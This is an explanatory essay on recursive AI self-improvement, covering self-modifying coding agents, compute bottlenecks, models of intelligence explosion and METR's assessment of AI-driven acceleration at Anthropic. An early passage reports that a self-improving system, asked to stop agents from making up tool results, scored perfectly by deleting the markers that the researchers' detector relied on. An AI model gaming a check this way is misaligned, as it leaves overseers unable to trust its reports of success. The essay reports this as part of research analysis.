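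After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first. On a second test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The language model and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stayed the same throughout, and the tests came from outside the system. Since the task was programming, an agent that improved at the tests might also have become better at improving itself, but a better score alone doesn't prove that. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from making up results for tools they had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers'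 program used to detect made-up results.

Later systems tried to choose changes more carefully. The Huxley Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants do well, because an agent that programs well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do. In 2026 the Red Queen Gödel Machine let the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in stages that keep the standard from shifting too quickly. A fixed test eventually becomes too easy or stops measuring what matters, but an evaluator that changes can drift away from the original goal. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, makes a related point in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). If each new AI system may refine what counts as "better", he says, its descendants could be quite different after a few generations, which also shows how hard it is to get such a process going.

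A-Evolve-Training, another system from 2026, improved a model's weights. It ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model came 8th of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 to the top human entry's 0.87.

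Partway through, A-Evolve-Training found that candidates were setting new records on its own development test without doing better on the outside test. It began to treat a very high development score as evidence against a candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes this as the first practical observation that such a system might escape a misleading test. The system could discover this only because it still had an outside score for comparison, and people had chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

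None of these results shows that a loop gets better at making improvements. To check for this, Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test", in which researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improving system the same starting program and budget, then compare what each produces. Without this test, a later version may look better because it started from a better program. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four made this comparison.

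Chance can also make useless changes look like improvements. If a system tries 1,000 useless changes and each has a 1% chance of looking good on a noisy test, it will accept about ten. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently. So the published research contains fairly good evidence that AI systems can improve AI software, but very little about whether the improvements compound, though the leading companies may know more than they publish.

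Salvaggio's question about the "self" has a different answer for each system. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the code around a language model, A-Evolve-Training changed a model's weights, and AlphaEvolve changed a calculation that helped train later models. Salvaggio argues that where people draw a system's boundaries affects what they think it can do, and that no model can yet judge all the layers of its own construction equally well.

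Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He called the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the self-improvement loop to include people, automated tests and computers as well as AI agents, as long as each round adds to the capacity for the next. Bentley's standard is reasonable for a fully independent system, but progress could speed up without one.

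### Acceleration limited to checkable tasks

If AI systems improve fastest at tasks where results are easy to check, AI progress could accelerate in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI systems might therefore keep getting better at making training more efficient while improving slowly at running a business or caring for patients.

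For broad capabilities to fall behind, they would have to benefit less and less from more efficient algorithms. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency raises the value of AI in office work by 20%, the next by 10% and the one after that by 5%. Even if the doublings arrive faster and faster, the effect on office work may be small. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that broad capabilities could fall behind if they depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

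They admit the division is too sharp. A narrow acceleration might also cover much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the economy directly. Its methods could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. Patel's forecast depends on that spread, since he expects systems that excel at AI research to develop broader successors. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows this but doesn't predict it.

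The same difference can occur within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in areas where testing takes few resources, such as making finished models run more efficiently, than in designing new network architectures, where testing takes far more. The faster gains would produce one of their "growth spurts", which would last until further gains depended mainly on better architectures.

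## Experiments, hardware and time

Even if AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, they would still have to test their ideas, and the supply of computers might become the main limit on progress. Better judgement may reduce how many tests they need, but each test would still take chips and time.

The limit is tighter if tests have to grow with the models. Suppose a test is reliable only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of a company's largest training run. A company with as much compute for experiments as for that run can do 100 tests. If it then buys ten times as many chips and makes its largest run ten times bigger, it can still do only 100 tests, however many AI researchers it has. It could do 1,000 if tests of the old size were still reliable.

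### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

With more researchers, a company can plan its experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. If the elasticity between these two is 1 or more, a company can keep speeding up its research by adding labour alone. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits how fast the research can go.

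Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates that maximum with a standard formula. The table applies the formula, assuming labour and compute start out equally important, and gives speeds as multiples of the starting speed.

| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
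| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of the elasticity in other parts of the economy imply a maximum speed for AI research of between about 2 and 100 times its present speed. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity at about 0.7, which would let AI research run at most about six times as fast. Once research reached its maximum speed, better AI researchers would no longer help, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

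Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, training compute and the cost of renting chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

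They infer the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If a company buys twice as much compute per employee, it divides its budget as before, and the elasticity is 1. If it buys more, it is using compute in place of people, and the elasticity is above 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and the companies bought so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, halving the price corresponds to about six times as much compute per employee.

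They then made a second estimate, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Compute became cheaper, but the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If raw compute is what matters, they were buying more of it because it got cheaper, but under the second assumption they were paying more and more for large experiments that they couldn't replace with people. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

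The two results have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware as long as r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

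Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. The one based on raw compute has better data. But if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The version based on large experiments has a serious weakness in its data. They had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments each company could run therefore never changes in their data, although this version is supposed to measure the effect of such changes. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

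They also repeated the calculations with different data and assumptions. The estimate based on large experiments stayed close to zero or below it. The one based on raw compute was usually well above 1, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. By the formula behind the table, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let research run more than 300 times as fast, so whether the true value is near 1 or near zero matters more than whether it is just above or just below 1.

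Forethought's note, published four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, contains a reply to the argument about large experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. An intelligence explosion would therefore increase the supply of experiments as well as researchers. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that progress had not slowed over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer such experiments because the largest training runs had grown much faster than the global stock of AI chips.

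This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously in those ten years, and either could have made up for the missing large experiments.

Davidson also doubted that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI workers would become cleverer and faster too. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. If that is even roughly right, choosing better experiments can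 replace a lot of compute.

He concluded that the elasticity was probably between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a compute shortage has little effect early in an explosion and a large one later. The early effect isn't negligible under his formula, because 1,000 times the labour brings only a tenfold speed-up at 0.83 and a 32-fold one at 1. He tentatively gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

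More than a year later, the question was still open. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research but leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to future work.

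In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the estimates with Wu, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing records. They propose giving groups of researchers random amounts of compute and measuring how much each group discovers. If groups with 4,000 chips discovered hardly any more than groups with 1,000, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Random assignment matters because companies now give the most chips to the projects they consider most promising, which makes it hard to tell how much the chips themselves contributed.

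They also suggest testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. This would show more directly which of the two elasticity estimates to believe, but a full test needs as much compute as one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies have. A reader of the article doubted that such experiments would add much to the existing machine-learning literature and thought it would be better to study which real research tasks are hard to automate. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. An experiment with today's human researchers would also be weak evidence about a laboratory with thousands of AI workers for every large experiment.

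### Software, chips and power stations

A company can try to relieve the shortage by getting more hardware, but hardware takes far longer to improve than software. An AI system might design a better chip in a week, but somebody would then have to make and test samples, mass-produce the chip, and install it in a data center with enough electricity and cooling.

The feedback loops in AI development therefore run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, an AI agent can rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, developing a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the light-based process that prints the finest patterns on chips could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools still runs on the same model.

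Cunningham and colleagues add a slower feedback loop through the economy. If better AI raises output, companies can afford more chips and data, which may relieve a shortage of either. This makes it unrealistic to treat compute as fixed for many years. But companies must first earn the money from sales, then wait for the new chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a mathematical paper by Mikhail Burtsev, includes an example of how limited hardware could delay advances in AI. The example assumes that superintelligent AI needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. The result depends on how much compute is available when the software reaches human level. If there is eight times as much as human-level AI needs, hardware causes no delay. If there is only twice as much, hardware delays superintelligence. If there is three-quarters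 as much, it delays human-level AI too.

Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and the growth rate is low by recent standards. At 28% a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than 18 years. If compute tripled every year, the same increase would take a little over four. Hardware can therefore delay an explosion for a long time or hardly at all, depending on how much companies have already built when the software is ready.

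### Why infinite progress needs ever shorter rounds

Ord points out that the feedback in an intelligence explosion comes in rounds. Developers, human or artificial, must find a better method, train a model with it, check the model and put it to work before the improvement can help with further research. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Many mathematical models instead treat progress as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next.

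If every round takes at least some fixed time, progress can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose a system has an ability of 2 and squares it in every one-year round, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its ability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. Its ability is still finite at the end of every year, although the shrinking doubling time looks like the approach to a finite-time singularity.

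Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generations take 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (a year divided by the generation's number), they shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, and only about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

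Ord's theorem combines this with a requirement on the gains. Growth has a finite-time singularity if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. The two requirements are independent, so even enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

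He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each round multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with more than 600 digits. This process never reaches a singularity, because the rounds shrink slightly too slowly. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only a little shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability. This process reaches a singularity after about 101 years.

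The case with the singularity improves far less for most of that time. Its ability has risen by only about 225 after 90 years, while the process without a singularity passed a 600-digit number in just over two years. In those 90 years, the case with the singularity also goes through more than 10^97 rounds, which no physical process could do. So knowing whether a model has a singularity is little help in predicting how fast progress would be in the years anybody cares about.

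Even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This happens if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of ability. For example, if ability grows by 10% a year when it is 10, it grows by 20% a year when it is 100 and by 30% when it is 1,000. Ord suggests that this could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred an equation of this kind because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

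In the usual economic models, this kind of growth requires a special equation between those for exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time. Ord finds that when progress comes in rounds, this growth is the normal result whenever gains rise more than proportionally with ability and each round takes at least some minimum time.

### The shortest possible round

In Ray Solomonoff's example, AI systems design the chips they run on. Their speed doubles in ever shorter times and reaches infinity at year 4, so the example satisfies both of Ord's conditions. If a doubling can never take less than some minimum time, the speed no longer reaches infinity at year 4.

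| Time from the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 32 |

With a three-month minimum, progress stops accelerating before year 4. From then on the speed doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. After five years the systems would be 512 times as fast, compared with less than six times at the original rate of one doubling every two years. A one-year minimum would slow long-run growth much more than a three-month one, although either would keep the speed from becoming infinite.

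The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that Solomonoff's argument doesn't require machine speed to grow exponentially. According to Ord, Moravec found that quadratic growth is enough but linear growth is not. With quadratic growth, the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast, so the generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. With linear growth, the tenth is only ten times as fast and the twentieth twenty times, which is too slow for infinitely many to fit.

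The argument could also apply to training. An AI system that made training faster would shorten the wait for its successor, and the successor could speed up training again. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggest that this could let progress keep accelerating despite the time they take.

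But a company that doubles its training efficiency can either train the same model in half the time or spend the same time on a better model. The largest runs can still take three months or more after years of efficiency gains, which suggests that companies have mostly chosen better models. In an intelligence explosion they might choose differently, since shorter runs would bring the next improvement sooner. Each round must still take some minimum time, because data has to travel between chips and somebody or something has to check the result. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for any important round could shrink to zero.

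Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on checkable problems. These times can't be inferred from estimates of r. Nor can whether growth will reach infinity, because the estimates cover only part of the path and later growth could be faster or slower. Ord accepts an estimate of accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

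### Ceilings and what happens below them

Progress could also stop because nothing is left to gain. Ord distinguishes several limits. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts about the world, would lose a game from a hopeless position, and could not forecast a chaotic system like the weather very far ahead. A lower limit is physical, because any machine has only so much matter and energy to work with, and growth beyond the solar system would be slow.

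Other ceilings are specific to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip it runs on. A shortage of training data could leave a very intelligent system unskilled in areas where people have written little down. The process might also stall early because the first system lacked some ability needed to continue. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

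Some measures of performance can reach infinity while a system's abilities remain limited. A system that makes one mistake in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks between mistakes. If it improves to one mistake in 10,000, the average rises to 10,000. If it stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that a chart of such a measure could rise towards infinity while the system still couldn't do anything outside that set of tasks.

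He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce roughly exponential progress. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as it nears a ceiling.

A minimum generation time and a ceiling on ability still allow a very large jump. Suppose that ability doubles in every round, up to a ceiling of about a million times its starting level, or 20 doublings. The first round takes 12 months, and each later one takes 25% less time, down to a minimum of one month. The first nine doublings take about 44 months. The remaining 11 take 11 months, during which ability rises about 2,000-fold. At the original pace, those 11 doublings would have taken 11 years. In practice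 the last few would take longer, because improvements usually become harder well before the ceiling.

Jumps far short of infinite growth would also matter. Ord notes that if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) put the probability at about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. That figure is its authors' judgement.

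### When small improvements amplify themselves

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models delay and increasing difficulty together. Burtsev uses a reproduction number, which works like k in Fermi's reactor. It is how much an improvement helps later research, divided by how much harder that research has become. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. The reproduction number is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, if the research has become 2% harder, and 0.75 if it has become 4% harder.

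The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, more money, people or compute make progress faster without changing this number, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that improvements are amplifying themselves. Conversely, a system that has only just passed 1 may show no visible change for some time.

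The delay between cycles limits how fast amplification can happen. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers work on it. If the cycle shortens to three months, the limit rises to about fivefold a year. As in Ord's theorem, larger gains can only partly substitute for shorter cycles.

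The reproduction number can also pass 1 for an industry before it does for any company in it. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gets 0.4 from improvements made by the other. Neither could sustain the amplification alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. Robin Hanson's argument allows for this kind of shared acceleration.

Burtsev then assumes a fixed ceiling, with research becoming steadily harder as AI approaches it, and varies only the strength of the feedback. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way, and sets the speed so that, without feedback, human-level AI would arrive after 24 years.

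| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose values that would produce clearly different results. But even though the ceiling is the same in every row, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence ranges from 72 years to less than six months. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens that time by almost 20 years.

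In every row with a reproduction number above 1, the number falls back below 1 before AI reaches the ceiling, because the remaining improvements become too hard to find. The amplification therefore ends by itself. Burtsev adds that a new kind of architecture or training method could raise the ceiling and restart the amplification, so rapid progress might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

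## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Nobody has measured Burtsev's reproduction number for a real company. The rate at which AI models improve and the share of research that AI does are easier to observe, and both rose at Anthropic in 2026. These increases don't directly show that AI is speeding up its own development, because other things changed at the same time.

### Other causes of faster progress

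Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on a test and now gain 20. Over the same period, the laboratory hired more researchers, bought more chips and gave everyone a better AI assistant. Only the points it would have missed without the assistant are evidence of a feedback loop. The laboratory can't count those points because it has no otherwise identical laboratory without AI to compare itself with.

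Adding chips can explain an acceleration in AI progress only if training compute doubles more often than before. Each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so compute that doubles every year raises the score by the same amount every year.

A company can temporarily increase the compute for a neglected part of training faster than its total training compute. Suppose the total triples every year, and the company raises the share for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 30-fold in the first year and 15-fold in the second. If the share stays at 50% after that, it only triples each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, used this to explain a recent speed-up in measurements by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. The length of task that models could complete had been growing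 about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

AI progress has already sped up once for a reason other than AI assistance. Epoch's index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, notes that this was at least 18 months before he thinks coding tools became good enough to help researchers at AI companies.

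Industry totals can also grow at an increasing rate when each company's growth rate stays constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Revenue pays for compute, so this growth can speed up AI progress even if AI does none of the research.

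### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how writing eight times as much code affects research output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Under those assumptions, all of the standard economic models he used implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

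The estimated gain in output depends heavily on the assumption about the code. In one common type of model, if coding makes up half of a job, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much output. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output doubles. If coding is also just a quarter of the job, output rises by about 40%.

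In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

That is a very fast rise in the level of automation, but it doesn't show how fast research progressed. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run at most 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if Claude mainly led projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. It could be much larger if Claude also helped with the 74% of the work that people led, and the index doesn't count that help.

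AI could do a growing share of research for years without speeding up progress. Naam argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain the pace. Suppose AI makes researchers 30% more productive every year, but the next improvement also becomes 30% harder to find. Progress would continue at the same pace, but would slow down without AI.

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one such survey, about an Anthropic model released in the spring. It raises questions about what staff were asked and how long they spent answering, and suggests that their answers may have reflected a general impression. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the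 framing of the questions and its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months before. These ratings came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's overall work could speed up by much less. If the gain applied only to tasks that made up 55% of the work, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

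### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

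METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff on the project reached a similar overall judgement, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

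A well-specified task is one with an exact definition of a good result, such as fixing a program so that it passes certain tests. The index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved at other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions another of METR's caveats, that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, its pace has doubled, but if 13 points would have been typical for the earlier years, it is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR says its estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the models' effects in the real world.

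According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate also varied with the method of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

A few recent models strongly influence the estimated speed-up. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Training on three of these ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump in progress, with Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for it. Only METR and Anthropic have the data to check this properly.

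### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

If Anthropic's pace rose from 100 to 200 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would have been 120, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall speed-up, and 2.1 with its high figure of 3. All three results assume the 80% figure, which is itself a guess.

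METR seems to have reached the 80% partly by elimination. It had expected a large acceleration to require a notable increase in some input, because research has diminishing returns and has depended on growing compute. Training compute did not grow faster than before, while the use of AI increased enormously. The interviews and surveys were also consistent with a doubling due to AI. The inference is reasonable, but elimination works only if METR considered every other cause and measured it well. For example, a breakthrough by a few people could raise progress without any input growing.

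Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and made few fully independent contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. Anthropic's doubling therefore did not come from machines designing their successors by themselves. This fits the index, in which people led most of the work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also withheld a small amount of data from METR because it considered the data too sensitive. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

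In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and a "roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say how much.

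The redactions are a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic accelerated at all, since METR took no payment and, according to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Compute spending

Other researchers were more sceptical, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both giving their personal views. Critics objected that the public could not examine the evidence and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

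Anthropic's finances show how fast its spending could grow. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose about 12-fold in its latest quarter from a year earlier. Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, more than twice the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. These future payments can't explain past progress, but they make it unlikely that anyone will soon observe how Anthropic's research progresses with a fixed stock of chips.

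METR's finding about training compute is only a partial answer to the critics, because companies also use chips for experiments and for AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The leading companies have also greatly increased how much compute they use to run models.

Suppose a company doubles its pace of research by running ten times as many AI agents on new chips. METR would be right to attribute the acceleration to AI, because the agents did the extra work, but the critics would also be right that it depended on buying more compute. If the company stopped buying chips, it could run more agents only by making them more efficient, and the acceleration might end.

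AI could be speeding up progress even if the critics are right. Their point counts against the stronger claim that progress would keep accelerating without more outside inputs. To tell the two possibilities apart, we would need to know how much of AI companies' research spending goes to running AI workers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this. Noahpinion reported that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found a rising cost per unit of progress, but that doesn't settle the question either.

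AI progress also generates some of its own funding through sales. Cunningham and colleagues call this feedback loop self-evident for individual companies, but a company can sustain it only as long as customers keep buying more.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public statements changed a good deal in three months. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

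METR could only place the figure between 1.5 and 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. But a reader of the public version would probably have imagined much less than a doubling. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

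The number also matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

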